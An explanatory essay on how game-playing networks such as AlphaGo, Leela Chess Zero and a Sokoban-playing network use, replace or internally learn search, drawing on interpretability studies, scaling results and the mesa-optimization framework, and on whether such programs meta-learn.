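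The 2016 self-play network comes closer to showing strength without search, since it improved by playing games in which neither side searched. But it started as a copy of a network that had learned from strong human players, who read ahead. It was also much weaker than AlphaGo Zero's raw network. AlphaGo Zero searched during training, but it also had a better network design and trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the searching helped.

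If a network can learn the results of searching, more training should reduce the need to search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their two sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and tested them on the largest board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much in search. This held down to a search of one position, which is the network playing without search. At this rate, a network needs about 200 times as much training to play as well without search as it would with a search of 512 positions.

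Jones had expected a worse rate, since playing seemed to take much less computation than training. Jones's explanation for the difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position it might meet. Whether more training or more search uses less computation overall therefore depends on how often the program will play, because training is done once and the search is repeated at every move.

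If AlphaGo Zero searched as fast in tournaments as in its training games, it ran about 20,000 simulations in the five seconds it had for each move. As an illustration, if the rate for Hex applied to Go, a network playing without search would need roughly 4,500 times as much training to match the full program. But the rate may not hold in a game as large as Go. A 9 by 9 Hex board is small enough that Jones's best networks learned to play perfectly after about three hours of training on one GPU. The Hex networks also learned from a search of 64 positions at every move, so even in Hex, extra training replaced search only during play.

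AlphaGo Zero's raw network might also have been stronger if DeepMind had spent the same computation differently. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found how network size should grow with the training budget in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same rule holds for Go, which the paper leaves open, AlphaGo Zero's network was far too small for the amount of training it received, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. The paper also notes that a small network evaluates each position faster, which is a good reason to prefer one when moves have a time limit, but a team that only wanted the best raw network would probably have built a different one.

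### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tried to build a strong chess player that doesn't search during play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess server, and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken more than 24 years to compute on a single processor. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the opponent's replies.

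The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people tend to resign lost positions whereas programs play on. Playing on matters because the network was bad at finishing won games. When several moves would win, it could play one and then switch to a different plan on the next turn. The team fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning, so the program got a little help from a search.

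The network also remained weaker than Stockfish, the engine that produced its training data. In a tournament among the programs, the network was rated 2,299, against 2,711 for Stockfish with the time limit used to produce that data. With that gap, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 9%, counting a draw as half a win. The method also depends on already having a strong engine. It can transfer the results of a search into a network, but it doesn't show how to create a superhuman player without searching in the first place.

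The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Each played in three ways. The first used only the policy output. The second tried each legal move and chose the one with the best value output. The third used the normal search with 400 simulations.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
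| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's rating compared with its policy alone, and 566 to Leela's. These gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130, but they are hard to compare because the games differ, 400 simulations is a small search, and ratings from different tournaments don't share a common scale.

Chess puzzles can understate the gap between a network without search and AlphaZero with it. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search, but it was 171 Elo points behind AlphaZero in games. A puzzle only requires finding a winning sequence, while one bad move in a game can undo many good ones. *Stop Regressing* (2024) also reports closing the gap with AlphaZero, by changing how such networks learn to predict values, but that result is for puzzles too.

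Chess networks have improved since these results. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The new network's policy output alone reached a rating of 2,347, a little better than DeepMind's largest network, with about a thirtieth of the computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's BT4 network as grandmaster level on its policy alone. In that paper's test, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, which is consistent with grandmaster strength but doesn't establish it. The strongest programs still search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the best chess engine, which relies on a classical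 tree search with a small, fast network to judge positions.

In Go, the raw network's rating of 3,055 dates from 2017, and it was only several hundred points below the best human players. Later programs, such as the open-source KataGo, have better network designs and years of further training, so a raw network may now be able to beat the best human players.

Searching does not always make up for poor judgment either. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above the level that normally means a 99% chance of winning, but the game was a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's network gave a 76% chance of a draw without any search. A fortress is hard for a search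 because every line leads to another position that looks winning, and the end of the game is too far away for the search to reach.

### Networks made for a search

AlphaZero's large drop in strength without its search may mean that its network is specialised for guiding one. A policy that guides a search needs to suggest the best move but doesn't need to rank it first. A value estimate can be wrong about individual positions as long as the errors mostly cancel when the search averages over many positions.

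The drop alone is weak evidence for this, since looking ahead should help almost any player. Leela's policy output was rated 2,292 by itself, about the same as DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network, which was trained specifically to play without search. So learning to guide a search doesn't necessarily make a network bad at playing alone. AlphaZero's network may simply have been weaker, or too small.

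The 2016 program provides better evidence, because the network that played best without a search was not the best one to use inside it. Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without a search, it won 69% of games against the network AlphaGo normally used. Inside the search, it won only 5%, mainly because it took more than 11 times as long to evaluate a position, so the search could do much less in the same time. A larger network that evaluated each position only once took about one and a half times as long as the normal one and won 55% inside the search.

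Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can contradict each other. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and a larger version of noughts and crosses, because the correct result of every position in these games is known. In noughts and crosses, they could check the network on every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but its value output was sometimes badly wrong with high confidence. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

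This can happen because nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards agreement between the two outputs, which are only certain to agree if both are perfect. The search then hides the problem because it can correct a bad estimate by looking a few moves further ahead.

Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by turning the value output into a second set of move probabilities, with each move's probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the resulting position. They then calculated how far these were from the policy's own probabilities. This measure can overstate AlphaZero's disagreement. For example, if one of nine legal moves wins and the other eight lose, and the value output correctly rates them +1 and −1, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only about 48%. A policy that rightly gave it 100% would appear to disagree with a perfect value output. The outright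 contradictions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this formula.

Two changes reduced the disagreement by up to 76%. During training, the program sometimes chose its move using the value output instead of the search, so both had to be good enough to play. It also trained on whichever rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version of a position had the value most different from the original's. The games were all tiny compared with Go, and it is still unknown how common such contradictions are in a superhuman Go network.

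If the network is there to help the search win, it might be better to train it for that directly. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, did so for single-player problems. They kept AlphaZero's search and network but stopped training the network to match the search's choices and predict the final score. Instead, they used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, let each copy play using the search, and moved the weights towards the copies that scored higher. This method needs only the final scores, which is useful because ordinary training methods can't calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the search's discrete choices.

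The new method scored higher than AlphaZero's in several tasks, including a navigation problem in which the player has 50 steps to reach as many of 20 targets as possible on a 10 by 10 grid. The networks trained for score did better on this problem even though they barely improved at predicting the score or the search's choices. So a network can help a search without predicting well what the search will do or how the game will end.

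That result may not carry over to Go. Martin and Sandholm used very small networks and searches of only eight simulations, and a network that small may be unable to predict accurately however it is trained. Their navigation task also gives each attempt a score that can be slightly better or worse, while a game of Go gives only a win or a loss, which is very little information for adjusting millions of weights. AlphaZero's training gets much more information from each game because the search provides a target for every move.

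### Why the policy network matters so much

Removing the policy network lowered the 2016 program's rating by 813 points. This may seem strange, because the policy network had only learned which moves strong players tend to make, while the search could examine any legal move and use the value network and rollouts to evaluate the resulting positions.

The search relies on the policy network mostly because the program has no time to work out the consequences of every move. With about 250 legal moves a turn, there are about 62,500 positions to examine after one move and one reply. If the policy network can reliably narrow each turn to five moves, the same number of positions is enough to look almost seven moves ahead. The policy network also needs only one run to give a probability for every legal move, while the value network would need about 250 runs to judge them all.

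A move can also be worth examining even if it doesn't look good. Playing a stone inside the opponent's territory usually just loses the stone, but occasionally it kills a whole group. A value network that can't distinguish these cases should give the move a low value, since it usually fails. A policy network can still give it a probability of 10%, which is enough for the search to check whether it works. AlphaGo Zero's policy directly learns something close to how much each move is worth examining, because its training target is the share of the search's visits that each move received.

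The policy also reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates by concentrating the search on a few moves. When a program picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose each estimate of the chance of winning is typically off by 5 percentage points, and the errors are independent. Among 250 equally good moves, the highest estimate will be about 14 points too high on average, compared with about 6 points among five moves. Real errors are not independent, and searching further corrects many of them, but each correction takes time that the search could have spent on better moves. A policy trained separately on human games is also unlikely to favour the bad moves that the value network overrates.

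The 813 points are also an underestimate of the policy network's contribution, because the version without the network still used the simple patterns as a guide. With no guidance, that version would presumably have done worse.

More hardware might have made up some of the difference. MCTS approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, so in theory a search with poor move suggestions would eventually catch up. But using 22 times as many GPUs raised the full program's rating by only 250 points. A search without the policy network might gain more from extra hardware, since it wastes more of its simulations, but it would have a large gap to close.

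## Can a network learn to search without being given a search?

Training can produce a network that looks ahead even if nobody programs a search into it. The best evidence comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and a chess network provides more limited evidence. The question is still open for Go networks.

Whether a network can learn to search matters for AlphaGo because we can't determine what its networks do by reading its code. The hand-written search repeats four simple steps, but its simulations use networks with millions of weights, and those networks might do some searching themselves. If they do, people wrote only part of AlphaGo's ability to look ahead.

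### Why a chess network might have to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

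Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible weights for ones that perform well. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is also an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". AlphaGo's tree search doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote that search.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the same work, applies the idea to board games. It argues that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi may all have had a hand-written search for a reason. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how good each move is and plays the one with the highest estimate. The paper argues that a DQN trained to play chess well with a realistic amount of computation would plausibly have to "internally perform something like a tree search".

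One reason is the variety of positions. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of those bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one in front of it. Each situation therefore gets

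(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a network that does 20 bits of searching takes up 600 of it. With 10 situations, training without search gives each one 100 bits, while training with search gives only 60. With 1,000 situations, search is far better, giving each one 20.4 bits compared with 1 bit without it.

Go has far more positions than that, but they don't each need a different policy. A shape that is good in one corner is usually good in the other three, and a policy network can learn it once. Nobody knows how many different policies Go's positions require, so we can't use the model to determine whether Go is varied enough for a network to need a search.

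The other main reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a short description of a complicated policy. The route through one big maze is a long list of turns, but a method for solving any maze may be shorter than that list. If training favours simplicity strongly enough, a network might learn the general method even when trained on a single maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also give several reasons why a search might not develop. Training improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be no use. Searching takes time, and a network that passes each position through a fixed number of layers has little of it. A network with a memory is more likely to develop a search, because it can store intermediate results and build on them. A hand-written search such as MCTS also reduces the benefit of learning another one.

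That last reason applies directly to AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero's training also encourages the network to learn to search. The network learns to predict which moves a search of 1,600 simulations will favour, and looking a few moves ahead is an obvious way to improve those predictions.

The chess argument was hypothetical in 2019. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a grandmaster-level network that plays almost without a search. It comes close to the case in the argument, although it learned from Stockfish's estimates, whereas a DQN learns by trial and error. So we can now ask whether networks like this one have learned to search.

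### Byrnes and Christiano on the cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that learned search would be practical. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues, partly on grounds of speed, that people will design the main learning algorithms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than discover them through an automated search.

Differently trained networks with the same architecture carry out nearly the same low-level operations, mostly matrix multiplications. Ordinary programs for sorting a list and calculating a Fourier transform carry out very different operations, because programmers and compilers have fitted each algorithm to the chip. If a network needs to sort a list and nobody planned for it, training may find a way to do it with matrix multiplications, but this will be much slower than ordinary sorting code. Byrnes thinks the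 difference could be several orders of magnitude.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. "I don't think the slowdown is necessarily very large," he wrote, because people can choose an architecture that suits the fastest hardware, and a network can learn during training to use the operations that run well on it. He suggested asking more precisely how much slower the best single fixed circuit for both sorting and Fourier transforms would be than a circuit built for one of them. He expected that one design could run basically any algorithm anyone cares about with an overhead well below tenfold.

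Christiano also thought that machine learning differs from other engineering because it "already relies on incredibly massive automated search". He said the algorithms inside trained networks had improved enormously while the training methods changed little. Byrnes partly agreed but replied that people had also made important changes to the methods, such as inventing the transformer.

Byrnes then gave tree search as an example. If no human had ever thought of it and a network had to invent it, the network would have to query a model of the game repeatedly, keep track of where it was, play through part of an imaginary game, and then go back and update its estimates. Byrnes asked whether a plain LSTM, a standard type of network with a memory, could learn to do something equivalent. "I have a hard time imagining this working well," he wrote. He agreed that it was possible in principle but objected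 that it would be inefficient.

For Go, the size of the slowdown matters a great deal. AlphaGo gained 250 Elo points from 22 times as many GPUs, so a search that ran ten times slower might lower its rating by roughly 200 points, and it would still be a very strong player. A search that ran a thousand times slower would leave AlphaGo Zero with about 20 of its 20,000 simulations. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo played like a weak professional without a search and became superhuman at around 128 simulations a move. With 20 simulations, it would probably have been no better than the top humans.

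But Byrnes's example assumes that the network would have to imitate the kind of search a programmer would write. It might instead learn a search that its own operations can carry out with little computation.

### From written steps to learned ones

People wrote both the game rules and the search steps that AlphaZero uses. Researchers have replaced each with a learned version.

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, learns a substitute for the rules. AlphaZero's search uses ordinary code to work out the position after each move it considers. MuZero's search instead uses a network that takes a summary of the position and a move, and produces a summary of what comes next. Nobody specifies what the summaries should contain. Training only requires that they lead to accurate predictions of the search's choices and the game's result. MuZero plays Go at least as well as AlphaZero, so a superhuman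 Go program doesn't need written rules for its look-ahead. But people still wrote the search itself, which is MCTS.

TreeQN puts a tree search inside the network. It builds a small tree of learned summaries and uses the tree to estimate the value of each action. Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN to illustrate what a mesa-optimizer could look like, although it isn't one, because its designers built in the tree.

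MCTSnets (2018), also from DeepMind, keep only the basic steps of MCTS. The program selects a path, adds a position, evaluates it and passes the result back up. But each position stores a list of learned numbers instead of a visit count and an average value, and networks choose which branch to follow and how to update the numbers. Training can therefore change what the search stores and how it uses it, but not the order of the steps.

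*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), also from DeepMind, goes furthest by giving the network neither a planning algorithm nor a model of the game. Any planning had to come from ordinary trial-and-error training. The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), combines the LSTM's memory with convolutions, which update each square of a grid using the squares around it. It runs several rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

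| System | Predicting what a move leads to | Steps of the search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Written rules | Written |
| MuZero | Learned | Written |
| TreeQN | Learned | Written, inside the network |
| MCTSnets | Written simulator | Outline written, details learned |
| DRC | Nothing built in | Nothing built in |

The team tested the DRC on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to finish. Sokoban is a good test of planning because a move that looks helpful can lose the game many steps later.

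### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

The first sign of planning was that the network did better with more time. Researchers can make it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, which lets it compute before it acts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed extra time for those.

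Behaviour like this suggests planning, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC network. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose its actions because of them.

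The researchers used probes to look for plans. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

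A probe may succeed by working out the answer itself rather than reading it from the network. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the raw board. These did far worse, so the information was in the network. When they drew the predictions for every square on one board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

But a network can contain information that it never uses, so the team changed the plans to see whether the moves would change too. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then added numbers to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the way to the start of the long one. If the network was following its internal plan, it should now take the long route and still solve the level.

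Changes to the plan for the player's own route worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Changes to the plan for a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate over 15 extra ticks of computation, as one would expect if the network were improving them.

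*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how this works in a similar network. The network stores its planned moves in particular groups of activations. Its convolutions extend a plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network also uses a form of backtracking. At an obstacle, it produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them.

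This is a different kind of search from MCTS. The network extends many paths at the same time, which convolutions do efficiently, rather than playing through one imaginary game after another. Byrnes may therefore be right that a network would be bad at imitating ordinary tree search, but the Sokoban network shows that it may not need to. Bush and colleagues report that DRC networks outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although this doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

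The method may not suit Go, however. Sokoban is a single-player puzzle whose targets are visible from the start, so a network can work backwards from them. Go has no such fixed targets, and a player has to allow for the opponent's replies.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a closer comparison to Go because it has an opponent. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero without the program's tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

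Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept the ones that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, about 22,500 in all. In most of these, the player gives up a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then makes a decisive move, which is the third move counting both sides. If Leela looks ahead, it should compute something about the third move before choosing the first.

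Their main test was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece missing. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the network had been relying on the information in those activations. They chose alterations that affected Leela a lot but the weaker network only a little, so that simple visual cues were less likely to explain the result.

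The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the team also found the most damaging of the 61 squares that weren't directly involved. The average effect of replacing the activations on those squares was equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

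They also found a part of the network that carries this information back to the first move. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions, and one head in a late layer often moved it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Blocking all the head's 4,095 other connections had a much smaller effect.

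Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a knight. When the third move was a knight move, blocking the information that the knight heads carried from its landing square usually did serious damage, but blocking the heads for other pieces did not. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece will do after it lands.

Finally, a probe could identify the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This fits with the interventions, which show that Leela uses the information.

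These experiments show that Leela follows one line of play, but not that it compares several, which is what most people mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. So Leela's choice between two moves can depend on what it computes about later moves in each line.

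Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. The head that carried information from the third move to the first did the same for later moves when the squares formed a similar pattern, so Leela had apparently learned something reusable. But different heads mattered for checkmates than for other wins, and some types of position showed little effect, which looks less like one general procedure. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

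The distinction between search and learned rules may partly be a matter of degree. A rule such as "sacrifice the knight if the rook can then reach the open file" refers to a future move, and a network with enough rules like this would behave much like one that searched. The experiments do rule out a network that judges the first move only by how the board looks now.

### When the look-ahead loses

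A hand-written search has an advantage over Leela's internal look-ahead because a rule connects what the search finds to the move it plays. AlphaGo, for example, plays the move that its simulations visited most. In a trained network, nothing guarantees that the result of looking ahead will determine the move.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show that Leela sometimes has the right move in a middle layer but outputs a wrong one. They fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that chooses a move, to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. After filtering puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where the right answer appeared in a middle layer and was then lost, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

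The same kinds of test showed that look-ahead was working in the forgotten puzzles: Leela represented the third move, and this affected its output. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, many in only two moves. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

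Sandmann and colleagues traced the problem to the last layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Safe play is sensible in most chess positions, but here the preference for it outweighed a correct calculation. Leela's tree search could often correct such a mistake by trying the rejected move and finding that it scores well.

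### What we know about Go networks

Two other studies of Go networks examine what a network recognises in the current position, but don't test whether it represents future moves. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses 10,000 games with human comments to look for links between a network's activations and the concepts players talk about. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) breaks down a value network's estimate into the effects of small groups of stones.

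Ladders would be a good first test of whether a Go network has learned to search, because nearly every move is forced and there is only one line to follow. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders without any ladder-reading code. Its network may follow the chase move by move, or it may just check whether a stone lies on the diagonal. Either method would give the right answer in an ordinary ladder, so only a test like the one used on Leela could show which one the network uses.

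Even if a Go network does look ahead, this is unlikely to replace the written search completely. Leela's look-ahead fades after a few moves, and in the KataGo results, search added a lot to a network that may already have had some look-ahead.

### Language models that search in text

A language model can get around the limit set by its number of layers by writing out its reasoning, because each word it writes gives it another pass through the network and a record to work from. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) compares two ways of using this for chess, Connect Four and Hex. In external planning, a hand-written MCTS calls the language model for moves, the resulting positions and evaluations. In internal planning, the model writes out a search tree as text and then chooses a move.

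Both internal and external search made the model stronger. With external search, it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a normal chess engine. The team taught it the internal search by training it on search trees written as text, so the network learned to carry out a procedure that people supplied.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* reports that mainstream language models had trouble reaching even beginner level at Go. In the same paper, a model trained on both expert Go data and general reasoning problems played about as well as human professionals and discussed its moves in words. One model can therefore have both Go skill and broad reasoning, but the mainstream models' poor results suggest that broad reasoning alone was not enough to play well. Language models have improved quickly, so the latest ones may do better.

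### Would a learned search be general reasoning?

A network can be a mesa-optimizer and still be completely narrow, because the definition requires a search and an objective but doesn't require the search to work on more than one kind of problem. It is not clear whether Leela meets the definition, because nobody has found the objective it would use to compare lines of play. The Sokoban network comes closer to meeting it, but can only solve Sokoban puzzles.

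The learned procedures are also closely tied to their games. Leela's heads follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and the Sokoban network's convolutions encode what happens when the player moves one square. If the rules for the knight changed, Leela would presumably need retraining before it could look ahead properly again. The hand-written search is more general in this respect, since AlphaZero used the same one for Go, chess and shogi, given the rules and a trained network for each.

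Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban network planning sensibly in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared partway through. So it had learned more than a set of memorised solutions, but all these levels kept Sokoban's usual rules for pushing.

Looking ahead in a game also solves a different problem from general reasoning. A search through Go moves can find that a certain move loses a group, but it can't find that the player is bad at ladders and should spend a week studying them, because studying ladders is not a move in the game. To reach that conclusion, a program would have to search through ways of learning or practising and predict how each would change its future play.

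Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning suggests that training on Go alone is unlikely to produce a search that broad. They expect search to develop when a task is too varied for fixed heuristics, and they propose restricting systems to narrow tasks to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Go may be varied enough to reward looking ahead, but its rules never change, so a network trained only on Go gains nothing from being able to search in other games. Training on thousands of games with different rules would reward a more general method. Researchers could then describe a new game to the network and test whether it looked ahead correctly without any practice.

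## Does a superhuman Go program have to learn how to learn?

A Go program can be superhuman without learning how to learn. AlphaGo beat the best players in the world with networks that had finished learning before the match, and people had chosen the networks' learning rules. But AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and meta-learning might have reduced that number.

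### What people mean by meta-learning

People use the word for at least three abilities, and a Go program could have one without the others.

The most familiar form of meta-learning in Go is adapting to an opponent during a game or a match. A professional who has lost two games to someone who invades her corners early will protect them sooner in the third. This counts as meta-learning if years of experience made her this quick to adjust.

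A network can also learn while its weights stay fixed. If it has a memory, it carries activations from one step to the next, and these can record what has worked so far. Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A Go network with a memory might adapt to its opponent this way, so the categories overlap.

Finally, researchers can use training to discover a new learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes to a network's weights. They can then use the rule to train other networks from scratch.

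### What AlphaGo had

AlphaGo's weights did not change during its matches. Silver and colleagues write that they combined the networks, "once trained", with the tree search. They also tested AlphaGo Zero against "the exact version" that defeated Lee Sedol, which implies that a single version played the whole match. Retraining between games would also have been slow, since the 2016 value network took a week to train on 50 GPUs.

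The search tree grew during a game, and the 2016 program also stored moves to use in its rollouts. Whenever the search followed the move it rated most probable, the program saved that move along with the small pattern of stones around it. If the same pattern came up in a rollout, the program usually played the saved move. This is the closest AlphaGo came to learning during a game, but the saved moves came from its own search, so it learned nothing from them about its opponent's habits. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts, so it doesn't use this store.

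The search also used the same networks to suggest moves for both sides. Lee won the fourth game, and Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, told the University of Toronto that the program had given Lee's 78th move in that game a one in ten thousand chance of being played. A human opponent might have concluded from the move that Lee was good at finding others like it, but AlphaGo only searched the new position.

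People learned from the defeat instead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said it would help his team identify weaknesses it needed to address (Fortune, 2016). Maddison said the team would spend the next few weeks going through the games to see how to improve the program.

AlphaGo's networks also had no memory in which to learn. They were feed-forward, so each position passed through the layers once and nothing carried over to the next move. AlphaGo Zero's input included the previous seven positions, so its network could in principle pick up something about the opponent's last few moves, but it received no information about earlier games.

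People chose the learning rules. In 2016, the size of each adjustment to the imitation network started at 0.003 and halved every 80 million training steps, however well the network was doing. For AlphaGo Zero, the team based the training settings on what had worked in image recognition.

One refinement in 2016 let earlier learning improve later learning, but people devised it and wrote it into the training rule. At first, the self-play network's updates depended only on the game's result, z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). On a second pass through training, Silver and colleagues replaced z with z − v, where v is the value network's estimate of the result. If v was 0.9 and the network won, the update was only a tenth as large as before. If it lost, the update was almost twice as large. The network therefore learned most from surprising results, which made it slightly stronger.

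So the finished player can be superhuman without meta-learning in any of these forms. The process of making AlphaGo did involve learning how to learn, because the DeepMind team became much better at making programs learn. The version that beat Lee had trained for several months, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training.

### When networks learn to learn unasked

A network can learn how to learn, which is called meta-learning, without anyone building that ability in. Matthew Botvinick, Jane Wang and their colleagues at DeepMind showed that this can happen when researchers use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train a network with a memory on many related tasks.

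For example, suppose one slot machine pays out 75% of the time and another 25%, and a coin toss before each round of plays decides which is which. A network that always picks the same machine wins half the time on average. If it can remember its last choice and whether it won, it can stay after a win and switch after a loss, which wins 62.5% of the time in the long run. A network that keeps a running count of each machine's results can get close to 75% if the rounds are long. Training favours the weights that win most, which here are those that make the network use its memory to find the better machine. Researchers can then freeze the weights, and the network will still find the better machine in a new round.

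Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, tested a neural network on a version of a classic monkey experiment. The learner repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always brings a reward, and after a few trials gets a new pair. The first choice can only be a guess, but it reveals the answer. With its weights frozen after training on many pairs, the network usually chose correctly from the second trial on, as the monkeys had.

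Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected to calling this mesa-optimization. A mesa-optimizer has to run its own search. Staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss is a way of learning which machine is better, but it involves no search. A network that learns in its activations might be running a search, or it might just be following a good rule for using its memory, and we can't tell which from its success at the task.

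I think this objection is right about the term, but it doesn't affect the finding that the network learns with fixed weights. The finding may also be less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers gave the network its previous reward as an input and chose tasks that it could not do well without using that information.

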